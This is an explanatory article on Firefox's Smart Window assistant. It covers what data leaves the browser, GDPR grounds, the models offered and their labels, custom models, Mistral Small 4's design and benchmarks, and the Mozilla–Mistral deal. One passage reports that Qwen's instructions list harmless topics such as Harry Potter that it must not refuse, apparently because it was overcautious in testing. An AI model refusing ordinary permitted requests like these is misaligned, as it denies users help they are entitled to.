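The word "local" causes more confusion, because Firefox has other AI features that do run on the user's computer. Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice* gives page translation and image descriptions in PDFs as examples, and states that the content stays on the device. The image-description model takes up less than 200 MB on disk, according to *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox* (Ziade, 2025). Ziade, who worked on these features and on the server side of AI Window, explains that models able to handle complex conversations still need a server.

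Smart Window stores context locally, but data still leaves the user's machine, and some coverage blurs this distinction. SiliconANGLE described Smart Window as drawing on months-old research "all safely and privately within your own browser". Techlore, a privacy site, praised on-device AI and then called Smart Window a good approach because it stores context locally. The same writer doesn't want their data leaving their machine to train someone else's model. Once Smart Window sends the data out, the user relies on Mozilla's promise that nobody will train on it.

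Hiding the IP address also does little to conceal a user's identity if the prompt names them. Someone who asks about an order confirmation may send their name and home address with the page, and a job applicant who uses the form filler may send their full work history. Mozilla's claim that an AI service "cannot directly identify you or your location" is therefore true only of the connection, because the prompt itself can identify the user and can include their city if the question concerns a place.

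One tester in the feedback thread had read that Smart Window respected privacy, but gave up after finding that it required an account, calling it a "bait and switch". Another wanted Mozilla to disclose which data centres process the requests. The copy of Mozilla's setup notes mentions credentials for Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running models, which suggests that Google hosts at least some of Smart Window's models.

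Mozilla's general reply is that people choose whether to use Smart Window and what it learns from. *What's new in Smart Window*, a staff post by bkidane about the August changes, repeats that Mozilla doesn't retain transcripts, train models on conversations or sell the data. This addresses fears about advertising and training, but Mozilla still needs to link requests to accounts for as long as it limits each person's use.

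Mozilla says that only the user can see their chats and Memories, but warns that anyone who shares the device may see them too. A list of inferred interests is quicker to read than two months of browsing history, so a family sharing one Firefox profile may want to turn Memories off.

### Mozilla's legal grounds in Europe

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Mozilla relies on three for Smart Window. "Contract" covers processing needed to provide the service the user asked for, such as sending the pasta question to a model. "Consent" covers specific tasks the user requests and any chat logs they choose to share. "Legitimate interest" covers processing that Mozilla considers justified by its own aims, such as making the experience more personalised.

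Mozilla relies on two legal bases for Memories. It claims consent when a user asks Smart Window to remember things or deliberately gives it information, and legitimate interest in providing extra functions and personalisation. The difference matters because the GDPR doesn't accept a pre-ticked box as consent. If French users see the same ticked boxes as It's FOSS did, Mozilla would probably have to defend Memories drawn from their browsing as a legitimate interest. Users can object to processing on that basis. Mozilla must also weigh its interest against theirs, and better recipe suggestions are a weak reason to process two months of browsing history.

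### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can learn about the account token, the limit of three web pages and the system for grading chats by reading Firefox's source code, which is public. They can also watch what their own browser sends, as the tester who found the 10,000-character limit did. Together, these methods provide good evidence about what leaves the computer now. They are less reliable for predicting what will leave it in the future, because Firefox downloads some of its instructions and sampling rates from Mozilla, which can change them without releasing a new version.

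The servers are much harder to check. Anyone can read the proxy's published code to see how Mozilla designed it, but users can't confirm that the running server uses that code or keeps no logs. They also can't see what happens inside a model provider or Exa. An independent audit could test the retention promises, but Mozilla's privacy notice and safety article don't cite one.

In December 2025, before the beta opened, Ziade called server-side AI "a compromise". With the standard interface that most model services use, the provider receives the prompt in readable form, and the user has to trust its privacy policy. The alternative would be confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates data while a model processes it, so that the server's operator can't read it. Ziade notes that some Nvidia chips already support this, often with a slowdown of less than 5%, but that the major hosted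 models offer no standard way to use it. Mozilla's privacy notice doesn't mention any such protection for Smart Window.

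## Which models can a user choose, and how does Mozilla select them?

Smart Window users can choose among three models that Mozilla offers through its own server, or connect their own. When the beta began, the three came from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. In September 2026, Mistral Small 4 apparently replaced OpenAI's model. Mozilla tests models before offering them, but its published account of the tests includes no scores.

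### What the labels mean

Mozilla gives each model a one-word label, to help people who don't know the models choose between them. In May 2026, Mozilla described the choices this way on its help page:

| Label | Model | Maker | Who Mozilla recommends it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | People who want quick, short answers |
| Flexible | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | People whose tasks range from simple to complex |
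| Personalized | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | People who want answers tailored to them more often |

Mozilla says it chose the labels by comparing the models, but it explains only the Fast label, not Flexible or Personalized. Google's model was labeled Fast because it wrote shorter answers than the others and produced text at a higher rate. A shorter answer takes less time to write at any speed, but a user who wants a contract clause explained thoroughly may prefer to wait for a longer one.

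"Personalized" is the easiest label to misunderstand, because all three models can use Memories if the user has turned them on. Choosing Fast doesn't keep Memories out of the prompt, so anyone who wants impersonal answers has to turn Memories off. The Personalized model has little to tailor its answers to if the user has no Memories.

Some of the differences between the models come from Mozilla, which writes separate standing instructions for each one. Firefox sends these to the model along with the user's question. In an April 2026 copy of the code, Qwen's instructions required a web search before any answer that needs a disclaimer about health, law or money. The matching instructions for OpenAI's model required the disclaimer but not the search. Qwen's instructions also listed harmless subjects that it must not refuse to discuss, including Harry Potter and board game strategy, presumably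 because it had been too cautious in testing. A model's scores on public tests are therefore an imperfect guide to how it will behave in Smart Window.

### The line-up since September 2026

Mozilla has changed two of the three models since the beta began. It replaced Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which kept the Fast label. Staff planned this replacement for Firefox 152, or earlier if possible, according to *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article*, Mozilla's work ticket for the help page.

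Accounts of how Mistral's model was added don't quite agree. Mozilla (2026) announced the partnership on 16 September, calling Mistral Small 4 a new model for Smart Window and saying users could still choose from "a multitude of other AI models". The announcement doesn't mention removing any model. Two days later, Rudra (2026), in *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI*, reported that Mistral Small 4 had replaced OpenAI's model under the Personalized label, but also wrote that the other models were still available and that Mistral's was an "additional pick".

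These statements fit together if "the other models" means Google's and Alibaba's. That is the most natural reading, since Rudra names OpenAI's model as the one replaced. The line-up would then be:

| Label | At the start of the beta | After Mistral's arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Flexible | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba's Qwen |
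| Personalized | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Mistral Small 4 |
| Custom | A model the user connects | A model the user connects |

On this reading, Mistral's model was new to the list but didn't make it longer, and Mozilla's "multitude" was two other models plus any that users connect themselves. The evidence that OpenAI's model was dropped is one journalist's report, though a specific one. The picker in Smart Window shows which models are available today.

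Mozilla prepared the change well before the announcement. Mozilla staff asked in *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article for Fx155* for a help page covering Mistral by 1 September, the release date of Firefox 155. A French translation was ready by 10 August, five weeks before the companies announced it. Some users may therefore have seen Mistral's model in the list before they could read about it.

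Replacing OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with Mistral's model changed the makers from two American companies and one Chinese company to one American, one Chinese and one French. The number of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, stayed at two. OpenAI's model is open-weight, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes the new model as open-weight too. Qwen is also open-weight, so Google's is still the only closed model of the three.

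It is also unclear whether "Personalized" describes Mistral's model as well as it described OpenAI's. Mozilla says it evaluated Mistral Small 4 for Smart Window and mentions its performance in several languages, but doesn't say that the model tailors answers more often than Google's or Alibaba's. Mozilla may have found this in its tests, or it may have needed a model for an existing label.

### Is one of the models preselected?

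Mozilla asks users to pick a model the first time they open Smart Window. In May, its help page recommended Flexible, which used Alibaba's Qwen, to anyone who was unsure or had no preference.

Qwen was also the default in the code that spring. Mozilla's developers had marked its chat instructions as the default set, and the other models' entries in the test code had no such mark. The same tests checked that Firefox showed no model name if the user hadn't chosen one. So Qwen seems to have been a fallback for when the user hadn't chosen a model, not an option preselected on the user's screen.

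Mozilla hasn't announced a different default for France or any other country. In its September post, it said it can "integrate and recommend Mistral without removing user choice", but it didn't specify whether recommending means a line of advice on the setup screen, a preselected option, or something in between. Many people accept whatever an app suggests, so if the setup screen in France steered people towards Mistral, most would probably end up with it, even though the list was the same as in Canada.

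### How Mozilla selects models

Mozilla lists four things that it considers before offering a model:

- **Browsing tasks.** Engineers test how well the model summarises pages, answers questions about them and compares products. They run these tests themselves because the makers' published scores don't show how a model will behave inside Firefox.
- **Harmful content.** A separate evaluation covers sensitive requests, and Mozilla judges the results by how often the model refuses unsafe ones.
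- **Usefulness in real browsing.** Mozilla compares the candidates with one another, which is also how it decides on the labels.
- **Running cost.** Mozilla takes account of what a model costs to host and run, since it has to give every user a reasonable daily allowance.

These criteria are sensible, but Mozilla doesn't say how it weighs them, so it's unclear whether it would accept a model that was slightly worse at summaries but half the price. On the help page, Mozilla also doesn't name any models it rejected, describe the test questions or say how large the differences were.

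Mozilla has been much more open about Shake to Summarize, an earlier feature, released in September 2025, that lets iPhone users summarize a web page by shaking the phone. Mozilla's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, explains how the company chose the feature's model and says that the process guided later choices, including those for Smart Window.

Mozilla started with five candidates: two from Mistral and one each from Google, Meta and AI21. Each summarised the same set of web pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the summaries on whether they were coherent, faithful to the page, focused on what mattered and well written, and Mozilla averaged the grades. Mozilla used a model as the judge because the standard automatic measures count the words two texts share, which poorly predicts what people think of a summary. GPT-4o wasn't grading its own developer's models, since none of the candidates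 came from OpenAI, but Mozilla doesn't report checking the grades against those of human readers.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently ranked highest for quality, with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small close behind. The three were about equal on pages of up to 2,000 tokens, roughly the length of an average web page. (A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.) The gap widened on longer pages, which is partly why Mozilla limited the feature to pages under 5,000 tokens. Gemini and Mistral Small were also the fastest.

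Mistral Small was cheaper than Gemini. By November 2025, it cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had replaced the version Mozilla tested, cost $0.30 and $2.50. If a typical job is a 2,000-token page and a 200-token summary, a million summaries would cost about $260 with Mistral Small and $1,100 with Gemini. Mistral Small also had open weights, which Mozilla prefers when quality allows, and Mozilla chose it.

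For Shake to Summarize, Mozilla passed over the model with the best grades for one that was nearly as good, much cheaper and more open. It may have reasoned the same way about Smart Window, but openness isn't on the list of criteria for that feature, and Mozilla offers a closed Google model there. The task is also harder, because a Smart Window model must keep track of a conversation and decide when to search the browsing history or the web. The 2025 results can't replace the missing scores, particularly as they concern older models.

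### Switching between models

Users can change models as often as they like. The original way to do this is in Firefox's settings, under AI Controls, then Smart Window settings, then "Assistant model". In Mozilla's settings text, the label comes first, as in "Fast: Answers quickly", with the model's name underneath.

Firefox 153 added a quicker way to choose a model. Users can see and choose models in the assistant itself, according to Mozilla's *153.0 Firefox Release* (21 July 2026). Mozilla released this feature gradually.

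The quicker picker makes it practical to try the same question on each model, though each attempt uses some of the daily allowance. A good test is to ask for a summary of a page the user knows well, since they will notice what is missing or wrong. It is best to start a new chat for each model. Firefox resends the earlier messages, so switching mid-chat would presumably give the second model the first one's answer to copy and send its provider everything the user had said so far.

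The picker controls only the model used for chat. As of March 2026, Firefox always used Alibaba's Qwen to write the titles of saved chats, as a developer noted in Mozilla's *use remotely provided model name and owners when showing model choices*. A user who had chosen Google's model to avoid Alibaba's would still have had Qwen title their chats. Mozilla may have changed this since, but the models for web answers and form filling are also fixed, which raises the same problem.

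### Connecting a custom model

The Custom option lets users bypass Mozilla's list and connect a remote model, which runs on another company's servers, or a local one, which runs on their own computer. Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* gives instructions for both and warns that they are for people who already know these tools.

The remote example uses OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one account. The user creates an account, generates an API key (a long code that works like a password) and picks a model. The local example uses Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs models. In either case, the user then selects "Custom" under "Assistant model" and fills in three boxes:

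| Box in Firefox | Remote, with OpenRouter | Local, with Ollama |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | The model's ID, such as z-ai/glm-4.5-air:free | The name of the downloaded model, such as qwen3.5:4b |
| Model endpoint | The web address where OpenRouter accepts requests | An address on the user's own computer |
| API key | The code from OpenRouter | Leave empty |

OpenRouter has some free models, and Mozilla tells users how to find them. But Mozilla explains in its privacy notice that its data rules cover only the models it offers, and that the operator of a custom model applies its own terms, so a free remote model could be less private than one of Mozilla's. With a local model, the chat stays on the user's computer, except for anything the assistant looks up on the web.

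Someone who preferred OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could probably get it back this way, because it is an open-weight model that other companies can host. They would have to pay a host or find a free one.

Mozilla warns that Smart Window "may not work as expected" with a custom model, but doesn't say what might fail. The April code suggests some likely problems. A model that is bad at calling Firefox's history search may answer without searching. The model also has to put suggested follow-up questions between special symbols so that Firefox can turn the questions into buttons. If a weaker model gets the format wrong, the user could see stray symbols.

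Local models are also limited by how much text they can handle at once. Mozilla tells users of Lemonade Server, a second local program it covers, to raise that limit to 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. Qwen's standing instructions took up roughly 3,000 words in April. If a custom model gets instructions of similar length, and Firefox adds up to 10,000 characters from a page, as one tester found, one page would fit comfortably. Two long pages would not fit, even though comparing two pages is one of Smart Window's main uses.

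Local models are also usually much smaller. The number before the "b" in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Mozilla's Ollama example has 4 billion, while the Qwen model on Mozilla's own list has 235 billion. A small model may be good enough to summarise an article, but someone who switches to one for privacy will probably get some worse answers.

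### How much choice does this give?

Mozilla's *AI on your terms* argues for offering several models because a browser with only one restricts its users and concentrates their data in one company's hands. The argument is about the sidebar chatbots, but it applies to Smart Window too. A user who distrusts Google can pick Mistral, and one who finds Mistral's answers poor can switch back in seconds.

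Mozilla still decides which models are on the list and reserves the right to remove them at any time. OpenAI's model appears to be gone, so users who liked it may have lost that option. In the spring, Firefox saved a user's choice as a number instead of a model's name: 1 for Google's model, 2 for Alibaba's, 3 for OpenAI's and 0 for a custom one. It then looked up the number in a list that it downloads from Mozilla and used whatever model it found there, so a change to that list could switch a user to a different model.

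This gives users the upgrade automatically when Google releases a better version of the same model. But if Mozilla gave Mistral the number 3, people who had chosen OpenAI's model in May would have moved to Mistral's in September without choosing it. Mozilla may have told them or asked them to pick again, though its announcement mentions neither. In March, developers also recognised that Firefox could show the old model's name while using the newer model, and they were working to take the name and the model from the same list.

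The labels have made it harder to choose a model by company. Windows Report's *Firefox Nightly Smart Window exposes real AI models* describes an early test version that showed only the labels, before Mozilla added the models' names to the settings page. The setup screen still had no names when OMG! Ubuntu tried the beta in March. Mozilla's developers then added each model's maker to that screen.

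Even this didn't always work. Rudra chose "Personal" when setting up Smart Window for It's FOSS a couple of months later, and only afterwards noticed that the model was OpenAI's and switched to Alibaba's. Rudra writes about software for a living, so less attentive users have probably made the same choice and never found out whose model they were using. They can ask the assistant, which has instructions to be honest about its model. In April, though, those instructions were to answer "Qwen" or "GPT", and plenty of people won't know that Qwen belongs to Alibaba.

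A custom model gives users the most freedom, but few people will set one up because it requires knowing what an endpoint is, and often owning a powerful computer or paying a second company. Nearly everyone else can choose from three models in Smart Window, which is more choice than a single-model browser offers. Mozilla could help users choose by publishing its test results for each model and telling them when the model behind a label changes.

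## What is Mistral Small 4, and why did Mozilla choose it?

Mistral Small 4 is an open-weight language model that Mistral released in March 2026, about six months before it joined Smart Window. It is cheap to run and gives short answers, but it is well behind the best models of 2026. Mozilla says it chose the model after evaluating its performance, including in several languages, but it hasn't published the scores. Results from outside tests are mixed.

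### The model in brief

Mistral used to offer separate models for ordinary chat, step-by-step reasoning, programming and images. It combined them in Small 4, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026). The main facts come from that announcement and from the model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*:

| Feature | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|
| Release date | 16 March 2026 |
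| Full name | Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603 |
| Total parameters | 119 billion |
| Active parameters | 6 to 6.5 billion for each token |
| Context length | 256k tokens |
| Input and output | Text and images in, text out |
| Languages | "Dozens", including English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic |
| Reasoning settings | "none" or "high" |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
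| Mistral's list price | $0.15 per million tokens read, $0.60 per million written |

The context length is the most text the model can handle at once. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) gives the exact limit as 262,144 tokens, or nearly 200,000 English words. Smart Window probably uses very little of that capacity, because Firefox apparently cuts long pages short.

The reasoning setting affects users more. On "high", the model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and on "none" it answers straight away. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that the first word of an answer took 14.5 seconds to arrive with reasoning and 1.6 seconds without on Mistral's own service. Neither Mozilla nor Mistral mentioned the setting when they announced the partnership. Few people would wait 15 seconds for each reply in a browser sidebar, so Firefox seems more likely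 to use "none". If so, many of the model's published scores don't describe what Firefox users get, because the testers had reasoning turned on.

### How a mixture of experts works

Small 4 is a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters work on each piece of text. In outline, it produces a reply like this:

1. The model splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers.
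2. The tokens pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a small component called the router scores 128 blocks of parameters, known as experts, on how well they suit the token.
3. The four experts with the highest scores process the token. One more expert, which all tokens share, processes it too, according to vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide from the makers of a program for running models.
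4. The layer combines the results and passes them to the next layer, where the router chooses again.
5. After the last layer, the model picks the next token of its reply. It then repeats the process for the token after that.

In the usual form of this design, the experts in one layer turn a token's list of numbers, x, into S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + g₃E₃(x) + g₄E₄(x). S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₄ are the four experts the router chose, and each g is a weight based on the router's score for that expert.

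The word "expert" is a little misleading, because the division of labour between experts emerges during training and need not match any subject a person would recognise, such as French or cooking.

The model uses only 4 of its 128 experts for each token, or about 3%, but about 5.5% of its parameters, because the shared expert and other common parts always run. Mistral's announcement lists 6 billion active parameters, or 8 billion including the layers that convert text into numbers and back, while the model card lists 6.5 billion.

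The benefit is speed. Small 4 is about five times as large as an earlier model in the series, Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters. Yet Mistral says Small 4 can handle three times as many requests per second as Small 3 on equipment set up for that purpose.

### Why Firefox reaches it on a server

A mixture of experts reduces computation but not memory, because the router may pick any of the 128 experts for the next token, so the computer must keep all of them in memory. The memory required, in bytes, is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 16 bits per parameter, Mistral Small 4's 119 billion parameters take up 119 billion × 16 ÷ 8, or 238 billion bytes.

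| Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters alone |
|---|---|
| 16 | 238 GB |
| 8 | 119 GB |
| 4 | about 60 GB |

Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes it less precise. On its download page, Mistral AI recommends the 8-bit version for accuracy and warns that the 4-bit version does worse on long texts. That would be a drawback for an assistant that reads web pages.

Willison (2026), in *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, gave the download size as 242 GB. Mistral's main version uses 8 bits and should be about half that size, so the download may contain two copies of the parameters in different file formats. The 242 GB total therefore may not confirm the 16-bit figure, even though it matches it.

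Many laptops have 16 GB of memory, and even the 4-bit version needs nearly four times that much, not counting the browser or the prompt. The active parameters would need only about 3 GB at 4 bits, but the active experts change from token to token. A laptop that kept the other experts on disk would have to keep loading them, making replies very slow.

Mistral says Small 4 needs at least four Nvidia HGX H100s, two HGX H200s or one DGX B200, all data-centre equipment. Mozilla therefore can't build the model into Firefox as it does with the small translation models. A server can hold one copy and answer many people in turn, and each answer takes little computation because few of the model's parameters are active.

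Someone with a very well-equipped workstation could still run the 4-bit version at home. Mistral lists llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, among the software that supports Small 4. The user could, in principle, connect their local copy of Small 4 to Smart Window as a custom model.

### How does it compare with other models?

In March, Mistral reported that in its own comparison, Small 4 with reasoning matched or beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model it apparently replaced in Smart Window, on tests of long documents, programming and competition mathematics. The document test is the closest to Smart Window's work. Small 4 scored 0.72 on it with answers averaging 1,600 characters, while Alibaba's Qwen models used about 6,000 characters to do about as well.

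Artificial Analysis found the same brevity but ranked the model lower. Its Intelligence Index combines the results of many tests into one score. OKX's *Trending topics* reproduces the results from Small 4's launch:

| Model, with reasoning | Index score at launch | Tokens written during the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | 52 million |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 78 million |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super | 36 | 110 million |
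| Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B | 42 | 91 million |

All four models have roughly 120 billion parameters, and Mistral's came last. This is consistent with Mistral's figures, since Mistral chose three tests and the index is broader. But it suggests that Mozilla replaced OpenAI's model with one that was weaker overall. The Qwen model in the table is not the Qwen3-235B-A22B that Smart Window offered at the start of the beta, so its result doesn't apply to Mozilla's Flexible option.

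Artificial Analysis has since switched the index to a different set of tests, which lowered Small 4's score to 4 by November 2026. The median for open-weight models of similar size was also 4. Small 4 took 1.7 minutes per task, against a median of 4.6, and wrote less than half as much text as the median model.

The best models are much stronger. On another version of the index, Small 4 scored 20 and xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 38, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4*. The gap has probably grown, because the leading companies have released better models since then, while the public version of Small 4 dates from March.

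A browser assistant doesn't need to top this index, which includes physics problems and long programming jobs. Someone who wants a three-sentence summary of a news article may be better served by a model that answers quickly and briefly than by a more capable one that takes minutes. The gap in ability is more likely to show when a user asks the assistant to weigh up several pages or decide whether to search.

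Mistral Small 4's low price is another advantage. At Mistral's list price, reading a million pages of 2,000 tokens and writing a 200-token summary of each would cost about $420. The older Mistral Small behind Shake to Summarize cost less for the same job, but Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost far more. The companies haven't said what Mozilla pays.

### How good is it in French, German and other languages?

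The broadest outside test is *M-GATE*, by Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) of the language-services company RWS. Between March and July 2026, they tested 53 models, including Small 4, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, in 30 languages. They measured translation and grammar separately, and Mistral's models did much better at one than the other.

In the translation test, each model translated 100 English sentences into another language and then, in a separate request, translated its own version back. Three other models compared the original with the result and scored how much of the meaning had survived. Three professional linguists scored 300 of the same pairs to check these automatic scores, and the two sets of averages agreed well (a correlation of 0.78).

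Mistral's models were among the weakest translators. On the harder half of the sentences, overall scores ran from 0.40 to 0.82, where 1 means all the meaning survived. Even Mistral Medium 3.5, which costs more than Small 4, scored only 0.56 with reasoning turned on.

This result matters less for French and German because the overall scores average 29 languages, including Fijian, Quechua and Dzongkha, which have very little text online for models to learn from. Across all the models, the average was 0.87 for French and 0.88 for German, but only 0.29 for Fijian. A model could therefore rank low overall because it is poor at Fijian, and still be good at French. Burkert and colleagues' public leaderboard shows results for each model and language, which are a better guide for a French or German user than the overall ranking.

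To test grammar, linguists wrote sentences meant to fool language models, half of them correct and half containing a mistake. The models had to classify each sentence as correct or incorrect. The researchers scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing and −1 is wrong every time. The best model scored only 0.36, with about 68% of the sentences right. Mistral's models ranked in the upper half, and Qwen3-235B came last with −0.34.

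Small 4's good rank on these trick sentences doesn't show that it writes better French than its rivals. The result looks like the best evidence for Mozilla's choice, since a model that is good at grammar should suit a French audience, but the test covered an unusual set of mistakes. The linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five other models had already got wrong, and the final selection favoured the hardest. Models that did no better than guessing on these sentences scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on ordinary mistakes.

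Turning reasoning on lowered Small 4's grammar score by 0.28, or roughly 14 more wrong answers per hundred sentences, although it slightly improved the model's translations. Small 4 was also among the least consistent models when the researchers repeated the test, so a user who asks it twice whether a sentence in a cover letter is correct may get two different answers.

The researchers also measured how many tokens each model needs for the same amount of text, which affects the price. Languages close to English, such as French and German, take about 1.1 times as many tokens per character as English. Mistral's models need 10 to 13 times as many for Khmer and Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, while Google's need at most 3.4 times as many. Small 4 is therefore much more economical for western Europe than for some other parts of the world.

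Other evidence is thinner:

- **Polish.** Small 4 answered 56.3% of questions correctly in a test of Polish language and culture, and ranked 101st of 165 models, according to a copy of the results on the benchmark site Codesota. Its score for Polish grammar was 56%.
- **French knowledge questions.** The five leading models listed for French in Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* score about 93 or 94, and none of them is Mistral's. The list stops at five, so it doesn't show how far behind Small 4 is. Burkert and colleagues also argue that such tests mostly measure what a model knows, not how well it handles the language.
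- **French users' preferences.** The French government runs a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. aivancity reports that Mistral Medium 3.1 once came first there, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. That is a different, older model, and people can prefer a well-written answer that is wrong.

*compar:IA* (2026), the government project's own account, reports that French typically makes up a very small share of the text used to train the major open models. A company that took more care over French could have an advantage, but none of these tests shows that Small 4 has one.

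### Does multilingual performance explain the choice?

Mozilla called multilingual performance "an important part of the fit". It may well have tested Small 4 on French pages and found it better than OpenAI's model. Such a test would be more relevant than anything above because it would measure performance on the actual task. But without scores, readers can't tell whether Small 4 was much better, slightly better or no better, or which languages Mozilla tested.

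The public evidence better supports other reasons. Small 4 is fast, gives short answers and is cheap, and Mozilla says running cost is one of the four things it considers. The model also has open weights, which were one reason Mozilla chose an earlier Mistral model for Shake to Summarize. Mistral is a French company, which suited a launch in France. The stated reason may still be true, but Small 4 could have been a sensible choice even if it were only good enough in French.

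Mozilla could clear this up by asking each Smart Window model the same questions about the same hundred French pages, then having French speakers mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The same test in German would be useful before a launch in Germany.

### Does Firefox use a specially tuned version?

Smart Window probably doesn't use the standard version of Mistral Small 4, though neither company has ruled it out. In the September announcement, Mozilla described "multilingual and multicultural tuning" as a core feature of the model. Mistral AI's *Mistral x Mozilla*, published the same day, says the company was fine-tuning its models on regional languages and dialects. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations in Quebec French.

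Neither Mozilla nor Mistral mentions a separate version of the model for Firefox. Mozilla calls the model in Firefox Mistral Small 4, the same name as the public one, and Mistral wrote only that its models power Smart Window. Mistral was describing its models in general, and it didn't name any regional language, dialect or source of training text. Rudra wrote that Mistral had tuned the model directly on regional languages, but linked to the public model card and cited no evidence beyond the companies' claims.

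The model card is also inconclusive. The eleven languages that Mistral names there are all major national ones. "Dozens" could include Breton or Alsatian, but Mistral gives no results for any individual language.

The dates also make a special version less likely. Mistral published the public model in March, so if Mistral is still fine-tuning it, the improvements will appear in a later version. Smart Window users would get them only once Mozilla switched to that version. Meanwhile, Mozilla can change the model's behavior by rewriting its standing instructions. For example, it could make Smart Window feel more French without extra training by telling the model to answer in the language of the page.

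### Open-weight or open-source?

Small 4 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. "Open-source" is a stronger claim. For ordinary software, it means people can get the source code, the human-readable instructions from which the program is built. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the training code and data, since these produced the parameters.

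Small 4 doesn't meet that standard. NVIDIA's description of the model lists Mistral's methods for collecting and labelling the training data as "Undisclosed". Outsiders can run and adapt the model, but they can't rebuild it or look up what data it was trained on.

Mistral and Mozilla use the terms "open source" and "open-weight" loosely. Mistral called Small 4 "fully open source" in March but "open-weight" on its download page. In September, it used both terms in the same paragraph about the partnership. Mozilla described the partnership as offering an "open-source AI model". The model has an open-source licence, as Mistral says on the model card, but "fully open source" suggests that the training data is available too.

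Open weights benefit Firefox users in two ways. Researchers can test the model Firefox uses without asking Mistral's permission, and people who like it could keep using it if Mozilla dropped it from the menu. The second benefit is limited for people without a powerful computer, because they would need online access to Small 4, and Artificial Analysis lists only one company that sells it.

Mistral hasn't published the training data, which matters most for the claim about languages. Outsiders can't count how much French, German or Breton text the model learned from, so for now they can only test the finished model.

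## What did Mozilla and Mistral announce, and what does each gain?

On 16 September 2026, Mozilla and Mistral announced that Mistral would supply a model for Smart Window and that the beta was opening to users in France. Mistral gains a route to consumers, and Mozilla gains a European supplier as it expands in Europe. The companies didn't disclose who pays whom, how long the arrangement lasts or whose computers run the model. They argued that an independent browser can keep the AI market open, which is reasonable in principle, but Firefox is too small to do it alone.

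### Two accounts of one partnership

Each company published its own post, and the two differ on several points:

| Subject | Mozilla | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's role | Supplies "a new AI model", alongside "a multitude of other AI models" | Smart Window is "now powered by Mistral models" |
| Model named | Mistral Small 4 | None |
| Where | The US, Canada and France | "France and North America" |
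| Next countries | More of Europe later in 2026, with none named | The UK and Germany, "expected to follow later this year" |
| Storage of chats | Not mentioned | Partners agree to zero data retention |
| Main argument | Competition and user choice | Open distribution, local languages, user control and sovereign AI |

The biggest difference is in the first row. Someone who read only Mistral's post could easily think that Mistral's models write all the assistant's answers, when they write only some. Mistral doesn't mention that Google's and Alibaba's models are in the same menu. Two sentences after that wording, the post uses the more accurate phrase "will help power". Both companies are listed as the post's authors, so Mozilla put its name to the stronger wording too.

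Mistral also writes of bringing its technology to "people who use Firefox worldwide", but the Smart Window beta was open in only three countries. Mistral said it expected Smart Window to launch in the UK and Germany, which Rudra reported as something Mistral had "already confirmed". Mozilla, which decides when Firefox features launch, named neither country.

Belfiore (2026), in *Firefox lance son assistant IA en français, une première en Europe* on the French technology site Clubic, reported that Mistral's model was becoming the recommended option in the United States and Canada, a detail in neither post. If Belfiore is right, Mistral gained more than a place on the list, because its model also replaced Alibaba's as Mozilla's suggestion for undecided users there.

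### What they left out

Neither company gave any business terms. Their posts leave open:

- whether money changes hands, and in which direction
- how long the arrangement lasts, and how either company can end it
- whether Mozilla promised Mistral a guaranteed or prominent place in the menu
- who runs the model, and in which country

Mistral Small 4's licence lets anyone run the model commercially without paying Mistral, so Mozilla could have put it on rented servers and added it to the menu without a deal. The partnership must therefore offer something more, such as a hosting service, a lower price or shared publicity, but the companies don't say which.

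Mozilla probably pays for the computing, as it does for Shake to Summarize, which uses an earlier Mistral model. Mozilla wrote of that feature that "inference costs are entirely on us", where inference means running a trained model to get answers. Browsers have long sold prominent positions to search engines, and Google pays Mozilla to be the default in Firefox. An AI company might similarly pay for a recommended place in a menu, but there is no evidence that Mistral does.

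How users should read Mozilla's recommendation of a model depends on which company pays the other. If Mozilla is paying, it has a reason to pick a model that is good value, but if Mistral is paying, the recommendation is partly an advertisement.

Mozilla hasn't promised to use only Mistral's models, since it still offers other companies' models, and Mistral can't keep an openly licensed model away from other browsers. Mozilla also reserves the right to remove any model and hasn't said whether Mistral has any protection against that.

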